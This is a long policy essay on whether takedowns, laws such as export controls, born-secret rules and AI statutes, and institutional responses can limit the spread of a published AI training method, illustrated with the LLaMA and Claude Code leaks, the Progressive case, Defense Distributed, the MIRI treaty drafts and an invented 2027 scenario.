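In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted all four models as a torrent on the anonymous forum 4chan. People who download a torrent also send pieces of it to one another, so no single host has to pay for all the traffic, and no host can stop the sharing by deleting its copy.

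After the weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked in 2023, the company sent takedown notices, including one to GitHub over a tool for downloading the files. But the weights stayed in circulation, as the plans for 3D-printed guns had ten years earlier. Within about ten days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could compress the smallest LLaMA model to about 4 gigabytes and run it on a laptop. That July, Meta let the public download the next generation, Llama 2, so there was little reason to pursue copies of the first.

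LLaMA suggests that size is weak protection for a model many people want and can run at home. Size should be better protection for a one-terabyte model, since most people who downloaded it couldn't run it. That would mainly hold back hobbyists, because a company or government could easily store the file and find enough chips to use it.

### What the hosts may remove

Hosts don't need a copyright complaint to remove material that breaks their own rules. GitHub prohibits malware and code that directly supports an ongoing attack, but it allows security research that could help both attackers and defenders. It clarified this policy in 2021, after researchers objected when it removed a working attack on Microsoft's email software. (Microsoft owns GitHub.)

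Publishing a design for training models more cheaply wouldn't normally break GitHub's rules. GitHub could probably remove it anyway, because its terms let it close an account without giving a reason. But its staff would have no clear standard for deciding which designs were dangerous, and other sites could still host the same code.

Hugging Face can delete a model, disable downloads, or make people ask for access. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from 4chan's politics forum. These restrictions matter more for weights than for papers because fewer sites will serve very large files for free. But Hugging Face can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

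arXiv, the website where many AI researchers post papers before peer review, has moderators who can reject a paper before it appears. An author can also cancel a submission at that stage, but usually has only a day or so. Once arXiv has announced the paper, withdrawing it adds a new version with a notice and leaves the earlier versions available. arXiv deletes a paper completely only in rare cases, such as when the person who submitted it had no right to do so.

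arXiv keeps the earlier versions of withdrawn papers available so that readers can see what the author originally claimed. An author who becomes worried the day after posting a design can label it as withdrawn but can't expect arXiv to hide it. Even if arXiv makes an exception, other organisations may hold copies, because it lets people download its papers in bulk.

### What removal still achieves

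Removing material makes it harder to find, which can stop people who are only curious. PiunikaWeb reported that the original Claude Code files had become harder to find after the takedown notices, but did not measure how many people gave up looking.

Better evidence comes from film piracy. In January 2012 American authorities shut down Megaupload, a popular file-sharing site. The economists Brett Danaher and Michael Smith estimated that film studios' digital revenue then rose by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent, even though other sites still offered pirated films. Some people evidently stopped looking for free copies and paid. People seeking an AI design may not give up in the same way, because film viewers had an easy legal alternative and a company that wants a better training method has more reason to keep searching.

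The value of a removal depends on whom it delays. If a design makes first-stage training cheaper, a dead link mostly discourages people who could never have paid for the run. The large companies that could use the design may well have saved it within hours, because their staff follow the same forums as everyone else, so removal would stop very few of the readers able to use it.

A takedown could achieve more against a post-training recipe or agent software, which a casual reader could use the same day. It might also give the maker of a hosted model time to block a new jailbreak before many people have tried it.

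A takedown also signals that somebody considers the material illegal or harmful. Established companies may avoid Anthropic's leaked code for fear of a lawsuit. That deterrent would be much weaker for a method its author had published freely, since using it would normally be legal unless it was patented.

Removal can also endanger people who keep looking for copies. Within 24 hours of the Claude Code leak, criminals were offering malware disguised as the leaked code, some of it near the top of Google's results. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names created within a week, and confirmed that two distributed malware. The malware stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The leak and its publicity attracted the criminals, but a shortage of genuine copies probably made the fakes more tempting.

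### When attention makes it worse

In early 2007 hobbyists found a 16-byte key that helped them unlock the copy protection on HD DVD and Blu-ray films. That April the organisation behind the protection, AACS LA, demanded that websites remove the key. On 1 May the news-sharing site Digg began deleting posts that contained it, but users kept reposting it, and by that night Digg had stopped deleting the posts.

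A Google search for the key found about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning. People printed it on T-shirts, sang it, and encoded it as stripes of colour. AACS LA could at least change the key for new discs, although people soon found later keys too. Nobody can make a published training method stop working.

A simple calculation shows when removal is likely to backfire. Suppose it stops 90 per cent of the people who look for some material. The number who find it will still rise if the dispute makes more than ten times as many people look. More generally, removal that stops a share s of them backfires when the dispute multiplies their number by more than

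1 / (1 − s)

The number of web pages with the disc key rose about 32-fold overnight. If the number of people looking for the key rose as much, removal would have had to stop about 97 per cent of them from finding it to keep the number who found it from rising.

The cases of Claude Code and Google's withheld quantum circuits are less clear. The post about the Claude Code leak already had more than 29 million views early the next day, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Claude's code* (2026), so most of the attention probably came from the leak itself. But fear of a takedown did prompt Jin's rewrite, which spread more widely than any single copy of the original and was harder to challenge legally.

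Resentment may have helped the rewrite spread. Landymore called Anthropic hypocritical for invoking copyright after downloading millions of pirated books to develop its models, a practice that led to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Jin described the aftermath as "a massive sharing party". A takedown request from a large AI company could provoke the same reaction if users thought the company was protecting its profits.

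A company with thousands of chips may ignore an unknown author's post until a government or leading laboratory tries to have it removed, which gives the company a reason to test the design. Publicity about a removal can have the same effect, and GitHub publishes every valid copyright notice it receives, after redacting personal details.

If few people have noticed a post, asking the author privately to delete it is safer than demanding it publicly. If the author agrees and nobody else has saved a copy, deletion may remove the design completely. Once thousands have read the post, a removal campaign is likely to make more people curious about the design without taking it away from those best able to use it.

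## What can law do to prevent or punish publication?

Takedowns usually come too late to stop the readers best able to use a design. To do better, a government would have to forbid publication in advance or threaten a punishment that deters the author. Both are difficult in the United States. Courts there rarely allow prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. The laws that do permit secrecy mainly cover nuclear weapons, patents, exports and the government's own files. The new AI laws regulate companies that build very large models and barely apply to a person who explains how to build one.

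### The hydrogen-bomb article

The closest precedent is the 1979 case against *The Progressive* over its article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had worked out the design from public sources.

The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act. Scher and colleagues quote the 1946 version, which defines "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what officials have cleared for publication. Congress kept the category when it rewrote the law in 1954. The data need not come from the government, so a private person's idea about bomb design is secret from the moment it exists, a rule lawyers call "born secret". The Act also lets the government ask a judge to stop people from disclosing such data.

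According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, a university encyclopedia entry, Morland said that everything in the article came from unclassified sources, and the editors said the public needed it to understand nuclear policy. The government replied that the article contained restricted data. Under the born-secret rule, that could be true even if all of Morland's sources were unclassified.

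In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren recounts that he temporarily barred *The Progressive* from publishing the article on 9 March and set a hearing for a week later to keep that order short. On 28 March he issued an injunction to last until a full trial. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before, but he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*).

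Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, described much the same design as Morland's in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A paper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government then dropped the case because it had little left to protect. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records the dismissal on 1 October. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that autumn. Scher and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

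The court orders had kept the magazine from publishing the article for a little over six months. In AI, at the rates of progress given earlier, a delay that long would remove between a quarter and nearly all of the head start that others get from a published design that needs a tenth of the compute. But an order binds only the people it names and those who act with them, so someone else with the same design can publish it, as Hansen did.

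A judge would also need a legal basis for the order. Warren could cite a law about nuclear weapons, but Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, and two justices in the majority would have required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government would struggle to prove such harm from a training method that its author had tested on eight chips.

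### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies impose secrecy orders on new patent applications that affect national security. The inventor can lose the right to publish or even use the invention. Scher and colleagues report that agencies have placed hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents over the decades.

The government could impose secrecy orders on Davida and the Seattle engineers in the 1970s because they had applied for patents. A person who posts a training method on a blog usually hasn't. Even an author who wants a patent can often post first, since American law generally gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply. Secrecy orders therefore do little to stop people who want to give their inventions away.

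### Export rules and the exception for published work

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule that Scher and colleagues describe, the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, so an American organisation must get a licence first.

The main American export rules for dual-use technology exclude unclassified information that is already published or that the author makes freely available to the public, including on an open website. If the government added a training method to its control list, an author might need a licence to show it privately to one foreign colleague, but not to post it publicly. The rule could therefore discourage cautious authors from seeking advice in private without stopping anyone willing to publish recklessly.

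In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover models whose weights were already public. In May the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Neither the rule nor its withdrawal changed the law for someone posting a method.

The exclusion for published work is a policy choice, and officials have sometimes chosen differently. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators looked into whether he had broken export law for about three years, then closed the case in early 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a printed book, which people abroad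 could scan back into a computer.

Zimmermann had no large institution to protect him, so the investigation was a serious burden, but it took no copies of PGP out of circulation. An independent researcher who heard of his case might well decide to post anonymously.

### Is code speech?

A 2026 appeals court opinion, reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), describes how two academics challenged the encryption rules in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, wanted to publish his encryption algorithm's source code, the version that programmers write and read, but the government required a licence first. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The panel did not decide whether object code, the machine-readable version, was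 also speech.

Bernstein's victory was weaker than people often suppose. The court withdrew its opinion in his favor when it agreed to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the dispute had become moot.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. But it also held that the government could regulate code because of what it does, if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed.

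A third case went against the publisher. Eric Corley had posted a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate through code, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted the program's ability to unlock discs.

The three cases give an independent researcher a good argument against a licensing scheme for source code, but they do not establish a right to publish any code regardless of its effects. The government would find it much harder to argue that it was regulating a function if it restricted a description of a training method in ordinary language, because such a description isn't code.

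### Defense Distributed

The longest American dispute over dangerous files concerns guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department told the company to remove them while officials decided whether export law applied. It complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times and kept sharing them.

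Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The lower courts refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records. In 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release of the files.

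Two years later the federal government moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department. The department's rules exclude published information, which would normally have exempted the files, so the department wrote an exception. A file needs a licence if somebody posts it online in a form that a machine can readily use to make a gun's frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. A similar exception for AI could cover ready-to-run training code without covering papers. It would still have to survive a court challenge, and officials would have to define the code narrowly enough to exclude ordinary software.

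In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general separately threatened to sue Defense Distributed, which took the files off its site but mailed them to customers on memory cards and USB drives. That November the state made it a crime to distribute digital instructions for printing guns to anyone in New Jersey who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. According to *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* (Josh C, 2026), a 2022 amendment made the offence more serious. Defense Distributed resumed publication in 2020, but it now screens visitors and excludes people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

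The company also challenged New Jersey's actions in court, but the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of its case on 12 February 2026. The judges agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. They borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a free-speech right to rob one.

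*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a Richmond law journal, calls the result a new five-factor test. A court should consider:

- what kind of code it is
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what ideas it expresses, if any

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not describe its files in enough detail. They included plain text about gun laws and assembly as well as files ready for a printer, and the complaint did not distinguish between the technical files. The company had declined the lower court's offer to let it add the details.

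Commentators disagree about how much the ruling decided. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by the gun control group Everytown Law, treats the ruling as guidance for other states' laws. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their own code. Josh C writes that the ruling stops short of holding that gun files are unprotected, which seems right, since the court never decided whether these files were speech.

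The Second Amendment Foundation, which sued alongside the company, argues that publishing the files deserves as much protection as publishing a book (The Shooting Wire, *SAF Seeks Supreme Court Review in 3D Printing Lawsuit*, 2026). In August, the two asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. New Jersey at first chose not to reply, but it filed a response on 25 November after the court asked for one. The case's docket showed no decision as of 2 December (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026).

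### What the test would mean for an AI design

The answers to the Third Circuit's questions depend on the form of publication. A researcher who posts source code with comments explaining each step is plainly talking to other programmers. A package that trains a model after one click looks more like a tool, although its author could still argue that other programmers learn from reading it. Trained weights would be hardest to defend as speech, because they are billions of numbers that people run and hardly anyone reads. No court has applied the test to any of these, so this is a guess at how judges would.

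The law may be able to restrict weights and finished software more easily than papers. That would hinder people who can't turn a paper into working code, but it would do very little to stop a large laboratory, which needs only the idea.

Gun files also have an obvious use, so New Jersey could define its offence by the object they print. The same AI training code, however, can produce a medical assistant or a model that helps with cyberattacks. An AI version of the law would have to define the forbidden code by its efficiency or by the resulting model's power, and the code's author may know neither.

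### Punishment after publication

Punishing an author after publication avoids some of the problems of prior restraint, but under American law liability usually depends on what the author intended. It is a federal crime to teach people how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends somebody to use the lesson for a violent crime, or knows that a particular student plans to. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help murderers.

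An author who posts a faster training method hoping to get a job does not intend to help anyone commit a crime. Prosecutors would have a better case against someone who gave a design to a known criminal group and explained how to use it for an attack.

A mistake would probably not make the author liable to strangers either. The Third Circuit mentions an earlier case in which readers fell ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court in that case treated the book as ideas and expression, unlike an aeronautical chart, which it likened to a compass. A paper on training methods resembles the book, but software that an author presents as ready to use might resemble the chart.

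Other laws depend on a relationship that an independent researcher doesn't have. Trade-secret law can punish an employee who posts a company's method, but not somebody who invents the same method at home. Life-sciences funding rules apply to people through grants. Copyright protects code but not the method behind it.

### Whom the AI laws reach

The EU AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Its rules for general-purpose AI apply to whoever places such a model on the European market. A blog post about a training method is not a model, so the rules do not cover it.

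The EU AI Act's obligations could apply if the author also trained a model and released the weights. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model, which is about what eight H100s can perform in a year. An open-source release would exempt the author from the main documentation duties, but the author would still need to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP.

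California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far more computation than a person with eight chips could manage. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315 also has a revenue threshold of $500 million.

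These thresholds sensibly spare hobbyists and small companies from paperwork, but a published design could make the laws less effective without anyone breaking them. Suppose a new method cuts the necessary compute a hundredfold. A developer could then use 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model trained with 10²⁶, staying below both the Californian threshold and Europe's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but they took years to agree on the present ones. A regulator with the power to adjust them quickly would cope better.

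### Australia

The Australian constitution has no general right to free speech. Judges recognise an implied freedom to communicate about politics, but a rule on training methods would seldom affect it. In New South Wales, unauthorised possession of digital blueprints for making guns is a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. New Jersey's law, which punishes people who distribute such blueprints, has led to more than seven years of litigation over free speech.

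Australia also has a law that suits designs better, the Defence Trade Controls Act. It requires people to get approval before publishing technology on the government's military list. It also lets the defence minister prohibit someone from publishing listed dual-use technology if publication would harm the country's security, defence or international relations. If the government added certain AI training methods to the dual-use list, the minister could order an author in Sydney not to publish one, and the author would have much weaker grounds to challenge the order than an American would.

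A weaker right to free speech would solve the constitutional problem with an order against publication, but practical problems would remain. Officials would have to hear about the design before the author posted it and recognise its importance from small experiments. The order also would not stop a person in another country from publishing the same idea.

### Two drafts of a ban on research

Some people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, want governments to restrict the research itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. They published a draft treaty online with the book. The technical governance team at MIRI, where both work, published a separate draft agreement that November.

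In both drafts, an international body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Countries would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing the banned work. They would also promise not to assist or share it, including by publishing or teaching it. These duties fall on governments, which would need to pass their own laws before they could punish an author.

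The book's treaty reaches further, as a comparison of the texts shows.

| Subject | If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* and *Article IX* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any that improve frontier models' capabilities or efficiency | Those that significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed |
| Training on scattered or consumer hardware | Restricted in general | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites or is designed to evade the compute limits |
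| AI other than machine learning | Restricted in general | Restricted if it would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| Specialised uses, such as medicine | No exemption in the article | Exempt unless they advance general capabilities |
| Watching researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

The book's treaty would cover a training method 5 per cent faster than the current best if the method worked on frontier models, but the MIRI team's agreement probably would not. Both would cover a method that cut compute a hundredfold. A jailbreak prompt would fall outside both because it does not improve training.

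Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better training methods would gradually make their proposed limits on chips ineffective. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 7.3 days to reach 10²². With a method a hundred times more efficient, those 7.3 days of training would produce a model as good as today's methods produce with 10²⁴ FLOP, so groups of chips too small to be monitored could train models the agreement was meant to prevent.

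They also worry that a large jump in efficiency could come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

### A channel for accidental discoveries

Article IX of each draft requires every country to set up a secure way to report and contain restricted discoveries that people make by accident. This comes closer to what an independent researcher needs than any current American law. Somebody who stumbled on a dangerous method would know whom to tell, and could get an answer without posting the method to a forum.

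For procedures, Scher and colleagues point to the US Department of Energy's rules for handling sensitive data and its system for reporting unusual events. These serve institutions whose staff know the rules. A lone author might be afraid to report a discovery, because doing so also means admitting to restricted research, and neither version of Article IX grants immunity. The author may also want credit. A promise not to prosecute people who report promptly, together with a sealed record of who made the discovery, would address both worries fairly easily.

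The national agency would share reports with the international body, so the governments represented there might learn about every method that somebody thought too dangerous to publish. Good security would reduce the risk of leaks, but one of those governments could still be tempted to use a method in secret.

### How many people would governments have to watch?

Scher and colleagues think a ban is enforceable partly because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suggest that only hundreds are critical. A note to the book's Article IX cites David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

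That is a good measure of who can run a large training project, but a poor measure of who might post a useful idea. The people who posted ways to extend LLaMA's context window on Reddit would not have been on Luan's list, and half of the training innovations Barnett studied could have been developed on eight chips.

Scher and colleagues also give much larger estimates for broader groups, with about 70,000 people attending top AI conferences and millions or tens of millions having at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If officials interviewed each person for two hours a year, and each interviewer could conduct 1,700 hours of interviews a year, they would need about 80 interviewers for 70,000 people and almost 12,000 for 10 million.

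Deterrence would also have to be extremely effective. In the example of 1,000 people who could each publish a design independently, if a threat of prison cut each person's chance of publishing from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one would publish would still be 63 per cent. Each person's chance would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent to bring the overall chance down to 10 per cent. The agreement's drafters might reply that most people never discover anything important, so the real number is far below 1,000. They also expect a ban to change what researchers consider respectable, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. The drafters would also pay some experts to do other work, as Western governments did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

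### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly call the boundaries vague. Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" leave a researcher unsure whether an experiment is legal, especially when a gain may appear only at scale. Scher and colleagues would let the international body interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and update the rules. That would help researchers who ask, but it would also give officials wide discretion, and the MIRI team has acknowledged that it does not yet have good answers about the details. The book's wording is clearer because it is broader, but it would restrict a great deal of harmless work.

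Restricting publication could mean losing large benefits. A method that makes training cheaper can help a hospital or a poor country as well as a reckless company. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would keep existing AI services available and encourage specialised research. But they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies the restrictions. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who thinks open research is the best way to make AI safe, has little reason to agree. This disagreement about risk probably matters more than any detail of how the law is drafted.

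Power could become dangerously concentrated with or without the agreement. The agreement would initially put the United States and China in charge, and would create powers to inspect computers and question researchers that a government could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people at a private company. They propose narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is near and its builders can control it, but weaker if progress slows, because the world would then have accepted the surveillance to prevent something that was not imminent.

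An American ban on publication would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret rule as a precedent but note that no court has settled whether it is constitutional. A treaty would not remove the problem, because the Supreme Court has held that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. Limits on large training runs would be easier to defend in court than a ban on describing how to train a model, because they regulate conduct rather than speech.

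Enforcement abroad would depend on pressuring other countries. MIRI's *Summary* lists trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans, followed in extreme cases by cyberattacks or narrow military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. It acknowledges that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and relies mainly on controlling chips. A country outside the agreement could still host an author who posts a banned method under a pseudonym. Other governments would then have to prevent people from using the method by denying that country chips and lowering the amount of computing anyone may do without supervision.

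## What can institutions do in the days and weeks after publication?

Laws and threats won't stop every author, so institutions also need a plan for the day after a design appears. An invented case shows what such a plan might involve. On Monday 11 January 2027, an unaffiliated developer using the name Tern posts a paper and working code. Tern has trained small models on eight H100s and claims the method could use only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a frontier model that took 10²⁶, 50 times as much. By evening about 40 people have read the post and three have copied the code.

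### Checking the claim quietly

Most such claims are wrong, so somebody should test Tern's before anyone raises an alarm. A tester could train models with Tern's method at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, then measure how much compute a standard method needs to match each one. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the largest run with Tern's method would cost about $1,700. If the gain is fifty-fold, the standard run that matches it would need 5 × 10²² FLOP, cost about $87,000 and take just under three days on 512 chips.

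Suppose the gains are 50-fold, 35-fold and 25-fold. The method works, but the gain shrinks by about 30 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continues, matching the frontier model would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 5.5-fold saving.

Three small tests can't settle what happens in a run ten thousand times larger, so the tester might add a larger test. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Tern is right, 10²³ FLOP should be enough to match it, which would cost about $174,000 and take less than six days on 512 chips. The comparison would be rough, because the OpenAI model's performance also depends on its data and post-training.

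In the United States the obvious tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the government has renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its work as evaluating AI systems for security risks and making voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff wouldn't need Tern's permission to run public code, but they might lack the means. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argued that the centre had neither the resources nor the powers to deal with the most advanced threats. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models and could do this work, although it has no legal power over authors or hosts.

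The large laboratories could finish the tests soonest. Asking them for help reveals less than it would have before publication, because they can already read the post. But outsiders don't yet know whether the method works, so a leaked test result could show rivals that the effort is worthwhile, as Google's announcement did for its quantum circuits.

A visible investigation would have a similar effect, even without results. If an official names the post on Tuesday, thousands of people will read it by Wednesday, and some will assume that the government has confirmed it. One remedy is to make testing routine. A centre that checks 20 public claims every month could add Tern's without attracting attention.

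There is some evidence that quick checks are possible. EleutherAI tested RoPE within weeks of Su's posts in 2021. But it also published its results and code, which helped the method spread.

### Talking to the author

Someone should write to Tern on Monday, before the tests finish, to ask for a private conversation and a short pause. They should admit in the message that nobody yet knows whether the method is dangerous.

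Tern can still withhold a lot. People who try the code will probably run into problems, and Tern's answers could save them weeks, so an institution can ask Tern not to answer. It can also ask Tern to delay an improved version, keep trained weights private, or hide the code while there are only three copies. An author may find these requests easier to accept than a demand to retract the work.

In return, the tester can offer Tern a trial on 512 chips, which Tern doesn't have. It can promise to tell Tern the result, record the date of the discovery and credit Tern in anything it later publishes. A job is harder to arrange quickly. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions federal hiring, guest researchers and collaborations with non-profit groups. Any of these might suit Tern, but probably couldn't be arranged within a week. A laboratory could hire Tern faster, but Tern would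 then be helping it develop the method for itself.

Paying authors to stay quiet would be risky because, if word got out, people would have a reason to post alarming claims. Paid work on testing or defence avoids some of this problem because the author has to do something useful for the money.

No institution has the authority to make Tern agree. There is also little evidence that persuasion works. Leahy's reversal over GPT-2 is encouraging, but the model he withheld was a poor one. Persuasion is still worth trying, because a polite private message takes almost no effort and leaves every other option open.

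### When to approach the hosts

On Monday evening Tern could make the repository private without anyone's help. If Tern agrees but has lost access to an account, a host such as GitHub could act under its terms of service. A host might also agree to stop recommending the post while the tests run.

If Tern refuses, the choice depends mainly on how far the design has spread. Suppose the post has 60,000 readers and 900 copies by Thursday. Removing it would then probably do more harm than good, so the responders should leave it alone. They might still ask a host to remove a ready-to-run package that a casual reader could misuse the same day.

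### Warning people who can act

Institutions can warn defenders without naming Tern or describing the method. Cloud companies and export officials need to know that a frontier-level training run may soon take far fewer chips, and roughly how many. Hospitals and water companies need to know only that more groups may soon have strong AI models, and which repairs to make first.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a process for reporting dangerous AI abilities. A finder, who may be an independent researcher, reports the ability to a coordinator, who passes the important reports to defenders so that they have as much time as possible before the public hears. Under the proposal, Congress would choose a coordinator within the government, and an agency would take the lead on each kind of risk so that reports don't go to people who think someone else is responsible.

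One of the proposal's two worked examples resembles Tern's case. In it, people improve an open-source biological design tool until it gives real help with designing pathogens, and the government uses the reports to track the tool's progress and develop countermeasures. But the proposal mostly concerns what a model can do, and Tern has not trained a dangerous model. To handle a case like Tern's, a coordinator would have to accept reports about methods whose effects lie in the future, which are harder to judge.

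The United States has since built a coordinator for reports of software flaws. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing officials to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), it checks reports of software flaws found with AI, removes duplicates, and passes suitable reports to the disclosure system of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

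Gold Eagle could help if somebody later used a model trained with Tern's method to look for software flaws. It is less useful on the first Monday, when there is no flaw to report. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first.

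Companies may also hesitate to share what they know. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in August that the main legal protections for sharing cybersecurity information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them.

Someone would have to coordinate several agencies to respond to a warning about Tern's method. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might do this. But Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the force's purpose is to keep America ahead in AI and that Trump has called warnings about the technology a hoax. Its officials might therefore treat Tern's method as an opportunity and pass it to American companies.

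### Controlling the chips

Readers of Tern's post still need chips, and how many they need depends on the test results.

| H100-class chips | Time to match the frontier model if the saving is 50-fold | Time if the saving is 5.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 19 months | about 14 years |
| 760 | about 11 weeks | almost 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 6 days | about 7 weeks |

At the rental price assumed above, the run would cost about $3.5 million with a fifty-fold saving and $31 million with a 5.5-fold saving. Many companies could afford the first, but far fewer could afford the second.

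The row for 760 chips corresponds to the threshold in an American rule. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

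The rule was meant to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent the best chips in other countries when they could not buy them. Suppliers must now ask foreign data centres whether they have such customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It is too early to know whether the rule works.

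If Tern's saving is only 5.5-fold, a Chinese company that stays just below the threshold would need almost two years to match the frontier model, and the frontier would have advanced by then. If the saving is fifty-fold, the company could do so in 11 weeks without a licence. Officials would have to lower the threshold to about 15 H100s to restore the old protection. That would make suppliers ask about a huge number of ordinary customers.

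The legal basis may also be weak. The Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over such rentals.

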